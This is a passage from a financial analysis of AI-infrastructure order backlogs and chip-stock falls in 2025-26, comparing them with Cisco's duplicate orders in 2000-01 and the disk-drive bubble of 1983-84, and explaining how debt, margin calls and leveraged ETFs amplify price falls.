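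The result depends heavily on how often sound contracts are delayed. If 60% of them are, a delay raises the chance that a contract is unsound to only 13%, and the contract loses about 7% of its value. There are good reasons to think that sound data-centre contracts are often delayed. Jonathan Koomey, a data-centre researcher, told Roytburg (2025), in *Oracle’s collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits*, that large transformers can take four to five years to arrive and industrial gas turbines six or seven. When every builder is waiting for the same parts, a late building is weak evidence against any one customer.

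### Duplicate orders and Cisco's write-off

A backlog can also include duplicate orders, which customers place with several suppliers during a shortage, intending to keep only one.

Suppose customers want 100 routers a month from a manufacturer that can deliver only 80. Everyone has to wait, so each customer orders from two distributors and cancels the second order when the first router arrives. The manufacturer sees 200 orders a month, 80 deliveries and 80 cancellations. After three months it has a backlog of 120 orders from only 60 customers.

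If the manufacturer then raises production to 120 a month, it clears the queue in another three months. Customers can now get a router immediately, so they stop ordering twice, and recorded orders fall from 200 a month to 100. Customers still want 100 routers a month, as they did before, but the manufacturer has lost its backlog and half its orders, and it can make 20 more routers a month than it can sell.

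Cisco Systems makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. Shortages of memory and optical components slowed its production in early 2000, and by October it had a backlog of $3.8 billion, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. Customers and resellers who were tired of waiting ordered from several distributors, according to MHL News. Cisco treated the orders as real demand, so it stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts.

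Then large customers such as Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending in December 2000, at the start of a wider telecom collapse. Customers cancelled their duplicates, few new orders came in and the backlog disappeared. A supply-chain analyst quoted by the magazine CFO put the change in Cisco's growth at "from 40 percent to negative 10 percent". In April 2001 Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory and cut 8,500 jobs. By early May its shares had lost 76% of their value, or some $400 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths*. (Reports of the write-off range from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, partly because Cisco itself could at first give only a range.)

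Ian Bell, a former Cisco manager, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers placed two or three orders for the same product to avoid a late delivery. Bell left Cisco in 1999, so his account is better evidence of a long-standing habit than of how many orders in October 2000 were duplicates, a number nobody seems to have published. The habit was common in electronics. Karen Peterson, an analyst at Gartner, told CFO that manufacturers might ask for far more of a scarce part than they needed, because a bigger order gave them higher priority with the supplier. Such an order inflates a backlog just as a duplicate does, and it is harder to detect because only one supplier receives it.

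### How duplicate orders mislead a manufacturer

Armony and Plambeck (2005), in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, built a mathematical model prompted by the Cisco case. A manufacturer sells through two distributors, and customers arrive at each at random. A customer who finds one distributor out of stock may try the other. If both are out of stock, the customer orders from both. Customers cancel the duplicate order when a unit arrives, and they give up if they wait too long. The manufacturer sees every order and cancellation but does not know that some orders are duplicates.

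It then overestimates demand:

estimated demand = true demand × (1 + α × P)

Here α is the chance that a customer who cannot buy from the first distributor turns to the second, and P is the share of time that both distributors are out of stock. If both are out of stock 30% of the time and half the customers order twice, the manufacturer overestimates demand by 15%. In the router example, every customer always orders twice, so the estimate is twice the actual demand.

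The manufacturer also overestimates how impatient its customers are. When it delivers a unit to someone who ordered twice, that customer cancels the other order, and the manufacturer mistakes the cancellation for a customer who gave up waiting. In the router example, it would record 80 lost sales a month when it had lost none. Plambeck told MHL News that the business press had written only about the first error. The second error gives the manufacturer a reason to build more capacity, because it believes waiting drives customers away.

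Duplicate orders can also lead a manufacturer to build too little in the short run, even though both errors seem to point towards building too much. A customer waiting at both distributors takes whichever unit arrives first, so the two distributors' stocks work like a single pool and fewer customers give up. When capacity is very small, adding to it saves more sales if customers order twice than if they don't. A manufacturer that ignores double ordering therefore undervalues extra capacity, and if capacity is expensive, it builds less than it should. In one of Armony and Plambeck's numerical examples, this happens to a manufacturer that starts with 25% more capacity than demand. Shortages are then rare, so few duplicate orders inflate its estimate.

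As expected, a manufacturer that keeps re-estimating stable demand and adjusting to it ends up with too much capacity in the long run. This happened in all of the numerical experiments. MHL News mentions one example in which capacity is 20% above the best level.

Armony and Plambeck conclude that estimation errors caused Cisco's write-off and that the economic downturn was not solely to blame. The second claim is convincing, because Cisco was planning for growth when its customers had begun to cut back, and a backlog full of duplicate orders would have helped to hide the change. But their model, which has two distributors and steady demand, cannot show how much of the $2.2 billion write-off came from duplicates. Plambeck called the model "not very realistic" and said it was deliberately simple in order to teach a lesson. Cisco had also signed firm contracts with its manufacturers for parts,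 so it would have lost money in the downturn even without duplicate orders.

### Whether share prices value backlog correctly

In a 2003 study in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, Rajgopal and colleagues asked whether investors give backlog the right weight. Their 2001 draft covers 21,891 yearly observations of 3,170 US companies from 1981 to 1999. They measured how much a company's backlog added to a forecast of its next-year profit based on its current profit. They then inferred from later share returns how much profit investors had expected.

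An extra dollar of backlog was associated with 0.8 cents more profit in the following year. Investors had priced the shares as if it would bring 3.9 cents, almost five times as much. When profits fell short of that, the shares did worse than others. Buying the companies with the smallest backlogs relative to their assets and short-selling those with the largest would have earned 5.8% in the following year, after adjusting for company size. In a smaller sample from 1989 onwards, with controls for other known patterns in share returns, the same strategy would have earned 7.7%.

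Professional analysts gave backlog about the right weight in their profit forecasts, so investors seem to have relied on those forecasts and then counted the backlog a second time.

Baik and Ahn (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Changes in Order Backlog and Future Returns* by measuring the change in backlog instead of its size. They point out that size mostly reflects how long a product takes to make. In 1998 Boeing's backlog was more than 300% of its assets and Nike's was 79%, but Boeing's had dropped by 70% while Nike's had grown slightly. Using 32,738 yearly observations from 1971 to 1999, they found that companies whose backlogs had grown most returned 13.7 percentage points more over the next year than those whose backlogs had shrunk most. Investors had reacted too little to the change. In this study, analysts were also too optimistic about companies with shrinking backlogs.

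Both findings can be true, and Baik and Ahn reproduced the earlier result when they used the size of the backlog. Investors may be too impressed by a big backlog, such as Oracle's $523 billion, and too slow to notice when a backlog starts to shrink.

But neither study provides much evidence about contracts that run for many years. Only 7% of the observations in the draft by Rajgopal and colleagues had a backlog larger than a year's sales, whereas Oracle's RPO in June 2026 was more than nine times its revenue for the year.

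### AI backlogs in 2025 and 2026

| Company and report | Backlog | Share price | News about timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle, September 2025 | $455 billion | +36% | Forecasts of much higher revenue by 2030 |
| CoreWeave, November 2025 | $55.6 billion | −16% | A late data centre pushed revenue into 2026 |
| Oracle, December 2025 | $523 billion | −11% | Spending rose faster than revenue |
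| Broadcom, December 2025 | $73 billion of AI orders | −11% | An 18-month delivery period |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | $625 billion | −10% | Little |
| Oracle, September 2026 | $664 billion | +5.5% before the market opened | Faster delivery |
| Micron, November 2026 | 75% of 2027 capacity sold | −4.5% | None that day |
| Ambarella, November 2026 | Not reported | −19.8% | Customers delayed or cancelled orders |

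CoreWeave's report is the clearest case of a delay. The company's backlog had almost doubled in three months, but on November 10, 2025, it cut its revenue guidance for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because another company was late finishing a data centre. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the affected customer had agreed to a new schedule and that CoreWeave would keep the full value of the contract.

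CoreWeave's cut lowered the midpoint of its guidance by 3%, and its shares fell 16% the next day. Even if the whole backlog had slipped by three months, its present value would have dropped by only 2.4% at a 10% discount rate. Doubts about CoreWeave's ability to deliver on time are a more plausible explanation for the fall than doubts about the customer, which was willing to wait. CoreWeave relied on outside developers for many of its sites, and a problem at one could recur at others. Its heavy borrowing made any delay in revenue more serious. By the end of 2025 the backlog had grown to about $67 billion, so other customers, at least, were still signing contracts.

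Ambarella, which makes chips that analyse camera images, is only loosely an AI infrastructure stock. When it reported weak results in November 2026, it said some customers had cancelled or delayed orders to limit the cost of soaring memory prices, Deutscher reports. (Deutscher gives a share-price fall of 19.8% on November 25 and one of 19% the day before, but these may be the same fall.) A camera maker needs both memory and Ambarella's chips, so when memory becomes too expensive, it can put off buying the chips. The memory shortage that helped Micron sell most of its 2027 capacity therefore weakened Ambarella's orders. Because customers cancelled some orders and delayed others, the weakness was only partly a matter of timing.

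### Oracle's backlog and Oracle's revenue

Semafor's *Oracle shares soar on AI contracts* (2025) reported that Oracle's shares rose 36% on September 10, 2025, their best day since 1992. The company had announced that its remaining performance obligations (RPO) were up 359% in a year to $455 billion, much of it from OpenAI, and that it expected $144 billion a year from AI customers by the end of the decade. Its quarterly revenue was $14.93 billion, slightly below the $15.01 billion analysts had forecast, according to Earnings Whispers. Investors overlooked the shortfall because they were valuing revenue that was years away.

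Three months later Oracle's RPO beat estimates again, with new commitments from Meta and Nvidia, but the shares fell 11%. Ford and King report that Oracle spent about $12 billion on capex in the quarter, against the $8.25 billion analysts had expected. It also raised its capex forecast for the financial year by $15 billion, to about $50 billion, but left its revenue forecast at $67 billion. Cloud sales were slightly below estimates. Investors learned that the costs would come sooner but had no sign that the revenue would come sooner too.

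In partial defence, the finance chief, Doug Kehring, said that Oracle leases its buildings and doesn't pay for them until the developer hands them over, so a late building delays some of the costs as well. But he also said that most of the capex went on equipment, which loses value while it waits for a building.

The next day Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle replied that none of the sites it needed to meet its contracts was late. Both statements could be accurate if the contracts allowed some delay. The shares fell about 4.5% further, which removed roughly $25 billion of market value.

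The delay alone would not justify a loss of that size. Suppose Oracle makes a 30% profit on the whole $300 billion OpenAI contract, spread evenly over five years from 2027. If every site were a year late, the present value of that profit would fall by about $6 billion, and Bloomberg reported delays at only some sites. Investors may have taken the delay as a warning about OpenAI or about Oracle's finances. But other AI shares were also falling because Broadcom had reported results the evening before, so it is hard to say how much of the $25 billion loss the delay caused.

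In 2026 Oracle's RPO kept growing, to $553 billion in March and $638 billion in June. When Oracle (2026) announced the June figure, it also confirmed guidance of $90 billion in revenue for the following financial year. Even if all of that revenue came from existing contracts, it would be only 14% of the RPO. In March 2024, Oracle expected to earn 43% of its $80 billion RPO within a year. The backlog is now eight times as large but is turning into revenue much more slowly, which investors will miss if they watch only the total.

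Oracle's September 2026 report gave better news about timing. The company said it had delivered almost three times as much capacity as in the previous quarter, including more than 300,000 AI chips, and cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121%. The shares rose 5.5% before the market opened. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle shares rise as AI cloud backlog beats estimates* (2026) gives the larger backlog as a reason, but the backlog had also beaten estimates in December, while the faster deliveries were new. J.P. Morgan's analysts said the results should ease concerns, including those about converting backlog into revenue amid data-centre delays.

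At about $161, Oracle's shares were still 19% below their price after the December 11 fall, while its order backlog (remaining performance obligations, or RPO) was 27% higher. Lale Akoner, a strategist at the broker eToro, said Oracle's problem was "proving that its enormous data center build-out can eventually generate enough cash".

### Large backlogs that disappointed for other reasons

Broadcom said on December 11, 2025 that it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months. Its shares fell 11% the next day. Broadcom had given an unusually clear timetable, but the amount disappointed some investors. The company also warned that growing AI sales would lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs.

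Spread evenly over 18 months, the $73 billion backlog comes to about $12 billion a quarter. Investors who took that as a forecast were too pessimistic, because customers could still place new orders for delivery within the 18 months. In June 2026 Broadcom expected to sell $16 billion of AI chips in one quarter. When a supplier can deliver new orders before the backlog period ends, its backlog is closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

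On January 28, 2026, Microsoft reported remaining performance obligations (RPO) of $625 billion from its business customers, up 110% from a year earlier. It expected to recognize about a quarter of this as revenue within 12 months, and said 45% of the total came from OpenAI. Its shares fell 10% the next day.

The disclosure mainly showed who had promised to pay. Without OpenAI, the RPO had grown 28%. But concern about OpenAI cannot explain the whole fall, because Microsoft lost about $357 billion of market value, while OpenAI's share of the RPO was only about $281 billion of revenue, before any costs. Investors must also have reconsidered Microsoft's other business or the return on its spending. Growth at its cloud business, Azure, had slowed by one percentage point to 39%, while capex had risen by two thirds to $37.5 billion.

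Microsoft cut its capex plan in October 2026 because of data-centre delays, which affected it as a customer. Its shares rose after that report.

The fall in Micron's shares on November 25, 2026 had little to do with its backlog. Investors already knew how much of its 2027 capacity it had sold, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had predicted that the gap between memory demand and supply would widen that year, Deutscher reports. Several other chip makers' shares also fell that day.

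The case still shows how little a full order book for one year protects a share price. For the fast-growing company in the earlier valuation example, next year's profit made up only about 2% of its value. Contracts for 2027 cannot reassure investors worried about 2029, and they may not even fix the revenue for 2027. If a contract sets the quantity but lets the price follow the market, a 30% fall in memory prices cuts revenue by 30% even if the company sells every chip.

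### Whether AI backlogs are firmer than Cisco's

Cisco's customers could order from several distributors at once because cancelling cost them little. Many AI customers, by contrast, have signed binding contracts, and some have paid in advance. By June 2026 customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware for Oracle's large AI contracts. In the three months to August they paid another $11.4 billion in advance, up from $4.6 billion in the previous quarter.

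Advance payments make duplicate orders expensive. If a customer must pay a non-refundable 20% deposit, ordering the same computing from two suppliers and then cancelling one order raises its cost by a fifth. Advance payments also help investors interpret a delay. Suppose only 2% of prepaid contracts are unsound, instead of 10%. With the same slip rates as before, the chance that a delayed contract is unsound is then under 8%, instead of 31%.

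This is a good argument for the contracts it covers, but the $75 billion was only 12% of Oracle's RPO. The rest depends on whether customers can pay when payment is due. OpenAI had promised about $300 billion to Oracle and $281 billion to Microsoft, a total of nearly 12 times its annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. Even if those commitments are binding, OpenAI would have to grow enormously or keep raising money to meet them.

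The argument is also weaker further up the supply chain. A cloud company with a take-or-pay contract may still buy its chips and servers through purchase orders it can change. The same demand can also appear in several backlogs. OpenAI's promise to rent computing is part of Oracle's RPO, and the equipment Oracle needs to fulfil it is part of its suppliers' order books. If OpenAI cut its plans, all of these orders could shrink together, even though none is a duplicate in Cisco's sense.

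Binding contracts make a backlog less likely to disappear suddenly, as Cisco's did. But when a large customer runs short of money, its supplier often does better by agreeing to slower deliveries than by suing, especially if the supplier has no other tenant for the data centre. The total backlog could then stay the same for years while annual revenue fell well below what investors expected when they bought the shares.

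## How debt and forced selling deepen the falls

Borrowing can turn moderately bad news into a large fall in a company's share price in two ways. If the company has debts, it must pay its lenders first, so its shareholders bear nearly all of any loss in the value of its business. If shareholders borrowed to buy their shares, a fall in the price can force them to sell, regardless of what they think the shares are worth.

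When a company's debt causes the fall, its bonds should fall along with its shares, and neither is likely to recover without better news. Forced selling can lower the share price of even a company with no debt, but the price should recover at least partly once the selling stops.

### A company with assets of 100 and debt of 80

If a company has assets worth 100 and owes 80, its shares are worth the remaining 20. If the assets fall 5% to 95, the company still owes 80, so the shares fall 25% to 15.

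| Debt | Equity before | Equity after a 5% fall in assets | Change in equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| 80 | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | −50% |

A 5% rise in the assets would likewise add 25% to the shares of the company with debt of 80. In practice, lenders absorb a little of the loss when the assets fall. If a 5% fall makes them doubt that the company will repay them in full, the market value of its debt might slip from 80 to 79. The shareholders' stake would then be worth 16, a fall of 20%.

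### How neoclouds borrow against chips and contracts

A neocloud usually signs a customer before borrowing to buy the equipment. It sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and the customer's contract, and the subsidiary pledges both to the lender. The customer's payments go first towards interest and repayments, and the neocloud keeps what is left. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia's H100 processors as collateral. The contract matters more to the lender than the chips, because chips lose value quickly.

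Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of equipment and borrows $8 billion of the cost at 10% interest, which it will repay in equal instalments over five years. Its payments come to $2.1 billion a year. It expects the contract to bring in $3.0 billion a year after running costs, or 1.4 times those payments. Lenders commonly set a minimum for this ratio, say 1.2.

If the building opens three months late, the first year brings in only $2.25 billion. The ratio drops to 1.07, which breaches the loan terms even though the customer still wants the computing and the neocloud can still pay. The lender could demand its money back, but more often it will ask for a fee, a higher interest rate or extra cash from the parent company. Two more percentage points of interest would cost $160 million in the first year. If the parent sells new shares to raise the cash, existing shareholders own a smaller part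 of the company. CoreWeave's data-centre delay in November 2025 was of this kind, though it did not necessarily breach any loan terms.

### CoreWeave's debt in the autumn of 2026

In June 2026 CoreWeave issued bonds with a yield of 9.675%. By the week ending October 16 the yield had risen to about 15%, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If the bonds had five years left to run, their price would have fallen by about 18%. The yield was then roughly ten percentage points above that of US government bonds. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, they would need that much extra yield to cover a one-in-six chance of default each year. They probably expected a lower default rate, since lenders also want a reward for taking the risk.

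A higher bond yield indicates that new borrowing would cost more, although the interest on existing fixed-rate bonds stays the same. CoreWeave needed a lot of new money. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that the company planned capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026 and expected revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion. Capital spending would therefore exceed revenue by at least $23.7 billion. Borrowing that sum at 15% instead of 9.675% would cost an extra $1.3 billion a year, about a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue.

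Net interest costs already took up 23% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter, or $846 million out of $3.66 billion. The company made a net loss of $709 million, but without the interest it would have made a small profit before tax.

Published figures for CoreWeave's debt differ. The company reported total indebtedness of $35.6 billion at the end of June. Reuters put its debt at about $50 billion on October 15, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). The larger figure may include leases, which require payments much as loans do.

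CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in the month before it published these results on November 10, 中财网's *AI需求韧性凸显 CoreWeave三季报超预期债务忧虑缓和* (2026) reports. On the two days in that period with figures for the whole group, the richer cloud companies fell much less:

| | October 22 (close) | November 5 (during trading, Reuters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | −10.1% | −12% |
| Amazon | −4.6% | −2.5% |
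| Alphabet | −3.1% | −2% |
| Microsoft | −2.2% | −2% |
| Nvidia | −4.4% | −9% |
| AMD | −8.1% | −15% |

Oreskovic connects the neoclouds' losses on November 5 with the large debts they took on to build data centres. The comparison with Microsoft fits that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of debt, because CoreWeave has more debt than Microsoft and also has no office software or advertising to fall back on if AI disappoints. AMD has little debt relative to its size and fell further than CoreWeave the same day, so a company can lose 12% or more in a day without large debts.

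CoreWeave's bonds are better evidence, because investors worried only about growth in the 2030s would have had much less reason to sell a bond that pays a fixed amount. The bonds' yield jumped in October, before the midterm elections and while the company's revenue was well above the previous year's.

### The results of November 10 and the cost of new money

CoreWeave beat the average revenue forecast of $3.55 billion and raised its guidance for the year. Its shares rose more than 7% in late trading, a recovery that Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, ties to those results. Scott (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%*, describes a larger jump in the shares, with no similar rise in the bond market.

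Shareholders and lenders can reasonably react differently to the same results, because lenders receive only the agreed interest however well CoreWeave does, while shareholders keep whatever value is left after the debt is repaid. News that makes a great success more likely, but leaves the chance of failure unchanged, should raise the share price but have little effect on the bond price.

CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts, so they charge higher interest. CoreWeave can still borrow against equipment, take advance payments from customers or sell new shares. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that it signs contracts before it invests and that customers often help to pay for construction up front. Some analysts therefore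 thought the worries about its financing were overdone, according to 中财网, but Dina quotes another who called it "a structurally challenged business".

Neoclouds buy fewer chips when they cannot borrow, so their debts also affect Nvidia. The direct effect is small, since CoreWeave's planned spending for 2026 is about 5% of the combined total planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

Linked financing could do more damage. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies finance one another, much as telecom suppliers once lent to their customers. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Trouble at a company receiving the money would therefore hurt both its lenders and the suppliers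 that own part of it. These totals include money promised but not yet paid, so the amount at risk on any given day is probably much smaller.

### When shareholders have to sell

An investor who buys shares with borrowed money must keep their own stake above a minimum percentage of the shares' value, called the margin requirement. If the stake falls below it, the broker makes a margin call, and the investor must add cash or sell shares.

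An investor might buy $100 of shares with $50 of their own money and $50 borrowed from a broker, who requires the investor's stake to stay at or above 40% of the shares' value. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $80 and the investor's stake is $30, or 37.5%. The investor can restore it to 40% by selling $5 of shares to repay part of the loan. If the shares instead fall 30%, the stake is only $20 out of $70, and the investor has to sell $20 of shares. That is four times as much selling for a fall one and a half times as large. A fund that tracked the SOX and borrowed in this way at the June peak would have faced its first margin call after the index fell about 17%.

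Volatility limits can force even investors without loans to sell. Many funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more, to keep their expected daily loss about the same. If a fund set its holdings in inverse proportion to the VIX, the rise of more than 65% on November 5 would have made it sell about 40% of its shares in a day. Real funds mostly use slower-moving measures, which spread the sales over days or weeks.

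These rules do most harm when many funds own the same shares. A fund that loses money on Nvidia may sell Micron to reduce its risk, which causes losses at other funds that own Micron. In an August 2026 letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, warned about investors' borrowing combined with high valuations, market concentration and optimism about AI (FSB, 2026). The letter names leveraged funds, hedge funds and momentum strategies, which buy whatever has recently risen (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

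It is hard to prove that crowding contributed to a stock's fall. Analog Devices shares fell 17% on November 24, just after the company reported record results, which looks like indiscriminate selling. But the company had also forecast that its gross margin would fall to about 74%, and that alone could have disappointed investors.

Option dealers can also add to the selling. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so a dealer who has sold puts loses money when the market falls. To limit the loss, the dealer sells shares, and has to sell more of them the further the price drops. The IMF reported in April 2026 that, for the most liquid US indices and funds, trading in options had reached nearly 80% of trading in the shares themselves. Options that expire the same day made up about 60% of S&P 500 option volume. When dealers have bought more options than they have sold,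 however, their hedging steadies prices.

### Leveraged funds and the rebalancing formula

A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) promises a multiple of an index's return each day. A threefold chip fund should lose 18% on a day when chip shares lose 6%. To keep the multiple right for the next day, the fund has to trade near the close:

trade = fund assets × (L² − L) × the day's return

L is the leverage multiple, and a negative result means that the fund sells. A threefold fund with $10 billion of assets starts the day with $30 billion of exposure to chip shares, mostly through contracts with banks. A 6% fall cuts the exposure to $28.2 billion and the fund's assets to $8.2 billion. Three times $8.2 billion is $24.6 billion, so the fund must reduce its exposure by $3.6 billion. The banks on the other side of the contracts then sell the shares they held as a hedge.

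Inverse funds, which gain when the index falls, trade in the same direction, because L is negative for them and the formula squares it.

| Type of fund ($10 billion of assets) | L² − L | Trade after a 6% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | none |
| Twofold | 2 | sells $1.2 billion |
| Threefold | 6 | sells $3.6 billion |
| Inverse | 2 | sells $1.2 billion |
| Threefold inverse | 12 | sells $7.2 billion |

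The formula leaves out money that investors add to the fund or withdraw from it. If investors respond to the 6% fall by adding $1.2 billion to the threefold fund, its assets are $9.4 billion and it needs exposure of $28.2 billion, which it already has, so it doesn't need to sell anything. The IMF expects investors to add to the selling, because they tend to buy funds after good returns and leave after losses. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, notes that investors in leveraged funds often buy after falls instead.

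Holding a leveraged fund through a volatile period leads to large losses. On November 20 the threefold chip fund SOXL fell 32%, three times as much as its index. *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the fund was 90% below its June record when the index was down 43%. In an IMF example of the effect, an index that falls 20% and then rises 25% ends where it began, but a twofold fund loses 40% and then gains 50%, leaving it down 10%. South Korean retail investors had held about a third of SOXL.

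### How large the forced selling was

Forced selling causes a big fall only if it is large compared with other trading in the same shares. Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, doubted that leveraged ETFs had become more dangerous. They held $230 billion worldwide, or 1.04% of all ETF assets, and that share had stayed between 0.94% and 1.32% for three years. Glow still thought Bailey's warning was justified because investors might sell in large amounts at once.

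Leveraged funds' share of all ETF assets is a poor measure of the risk to chip makers, because so many of these funds bet on chips. Assets in US leveraged chip funds fell by $63 billion from their June peak to $100 billion in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国杠杆半导体ETF资产规模从峰值暴跌630亿美元，创4月以来最大回撤*. The remaining $100 billion is more than two fifths of Glow's worldwide total. Falling share prices could account for the drop even if investors withdrew no money, since a twofold fund loses about 40% of its value when chip shares fall 20%.

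Leveraged ETFs with $100 billion of assets would have to sell $12 billion after a 6% fall if they all targeted twice the daily return, and $36 billion if they all targeted three times. AMRO's estimate of daily rebalancing by all US leveraged ETFs is of a similar size, at about $50 billion. That is roughly four times the level in early 2026 and equal to 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures. The same sales would be a much larger part of trading in chip shares just before the close, because S&P 500 futures are among the most heavily traded contracts in the world.

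Traders often estimate the effect of a large sale with a rule of thumb:

price change ≈ normal daily move × √(sale ÷ day's trading volume)

If chip shares normally move 4% a day, forced sales equal to a tenth of the day's trading would lower prices by about 1.3%, and sales equal to two fifths would lower them by about 2.5%. These estimates are rough because other traders know roughly how much leveraged funds will sell, and can either stand ready to buy or sell first and make the fall worse. Even so, they suggest that these funds could deepen a day's fall by one or two percentage points but could not cause a 12% fall on their own.

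The timing also suggests that leveraged funds did not cause most of the selling. They do most of their trading near the close, but Reuters had already reported the SOX down as much as 11.2% before the close on November 5, and it ended the day down 12.25%. On November 13 the index recovered part of its loss by the end of the day, when leveraged funds should have been selling. Banks and fast traders may sell earlier in anticipation of the funds' trades, so the funds could still account for some of the midday selling.

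The IMF tested whether leveraged funds amplify share-price moves, using 2020 to 2025 data on 14 shares that have their own leveraged funds, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Arm. After adjusting for market returns and how strongly each share usually responds to them, it found that shares with more leveraged-fund exposure were more volatile only on days of market stress, defined as the 10% of days with the largest market moves. On other days, the funds may even have reduced volatility. This fits the idea that the funds amplify moves mainly in bad markets, but it does not prove that they caused the volatility, because speculators prefer leveraged funds on shares they expect to move a lot. The data also predate the funds' growth in 2026.

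The strongest case is South Korea, where the IMF notes that leveraged funds reportedly deepened the KOSPI index's 12% one-day fall soon after war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026. Fourteen new leveraged funds, each tied to either Samsung or SK Hynix, began trading on May 27. AMRO reports that on peak days the turnover in these and two inverse funds reached about 40% of total KOSPI turnover, although the funds' assets were less than 1% of the two companies' market value.

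Most of the 40% turnover was presumably investors trading the funds with one another rather than forced selling by the funds. If a company's shares fall 10%, twofold funds with assets of 1% of its value would have to sell at most 0.2% of the company. If 1% of its shares change hands on an ordinary day, that is a fifth of the day's trading, and the rule of thumb gives an extra fall of about 1.8%.

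In July, Korean regulators suspended new listings of single-share leveraged funds, banned their marketing and raised the minimum deposit. Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives* reports that the central bank attributed the KOSPI's swings between January and July more broadly to the market's concentration in chip makers, trading by foreign investors and changes in domestic borrowing. Hindustan Times' *Why leverage turned the AI chip sell-off into a market rout* (2026) says leveraged funds and margin calls deepened July's falls around the world. This is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the bad news at the time.

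### Whether prices recovered

Selling to meet a margin call doesn't reflect new information about Nvidia's future profits. If forced selling alone caused a fall, the price should therefore partly recover without any good news, as other investors buy shares at the lower price.

The SOX fell from a close of about 9,419 on November 19 to about 8,409 on November 20, but by November 30 it was back at about 9,439.

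But the good news of Huang's return to Nvidia came in between, on November 23, and the SOX rose 14.03% that day. Nvidia's own gain explains only part of this. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF, which was about 19% Nvidia at the end of September, gained 15.03% the same day. If Nvidia's weight was still about the same, its 30% jump contributed roughly 6 points, and the fund's other shares must have risen by about 11% on average, even though Huang's return does little for most of those companies.

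Forced buying may account for some of the rest. The rebalancing formula works in both directions, so after a 14.03% rise a threefold fund with $10 billion has to buy another $8.4 billion of exposure. Short sellers also have to buy when their losses grow too large. The next day the index fell 7.88% and lost 64% of the points it had gained. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, counted only three occasions since 1994 when a gain of at least 10% was followed by a loss of at least 7%, and took the quick retreat as a sign that the buyers lacked conviction. The reversal is some evidence that forced trading exaggerated moves in both directions that week.

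The evidence after November 5 is weaker. By November 12 the SOX was only 1.7% below its level at the end of October, so gains in other sessions had offset nearly all of the 12.25% fall. However, some of those gains came before November 5, and CoreWeave reported good results after that date.

The fall of December 4 came on a Friday, so by the next day there had been no further trading in which prices could reverse. Over a longer period, there was no reversal. More than five months after its June peak, the SOX was still 36% below it, even though its leveraged holders had been selling since July. New rounds of forced selling could have held prices down for part of that time, but such a long-lasting loss is more likely to come from lower profit forecasts or a higher required return.

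## Disk-drive makers in 1983–84 and telecom suppliers in 2000–01

Twelve listed makers of hard-disk drives were together worth $5.4 billion in mid-1983 and $1.5 billion by the end of 1984, a fall of 72%. *Capital market myopia* (Sahlman and Stevenson, 1985) made the collapse famous. Shares in the companies that equipped telephone and internet networks also collapsed in 2000 and 2001. In both cases, investors had priced in years of fast growth in a new kind of hardware, as they later did with AI, so both are useful tests of the explanations given so far.

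### The disk-drive boom

The drives, known as Winchester drives, stored data on sealed, spinning magnetic platters. At first most went into mainframes, but by the early 1980s they were cheap enough for small computers. Novel Investor, an investment blog, reports that analysts in 1979 expected drive sales to computer makers to grow from $27 million in 1978 to $700 million in 1983, or 92% a year. A year later they raised the 1983 forecast to $1.1 billion.

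Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, backed 43 drive makers between 1977 and 1984. Money was easy to find. According to Reaction Wheel (2015), 1983 was the biggest year for new stock-market listings since 1969. The venture capitalist Eugene Kleiner complained that investors now had weeks or even days to make a decision that used to take months, "because if we don't somebody else will".

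The twelve listed companies had a combined profit of about $100 million, and their shares traded at 54 times that profit. About a quarter of it was interest income. Without that income, the shares traded at 72 times the profit from making drives.

### The adding-up test

Novel Investor reports that Sahlman and Stevenson valued the whole industry at roughly $5 billion, using sales forecasts from 1983 and generous assumptions. Investors were therefore paying more for the twelve companies than the estimated value of the entire industry, which had more than 70 competitors at its peak.

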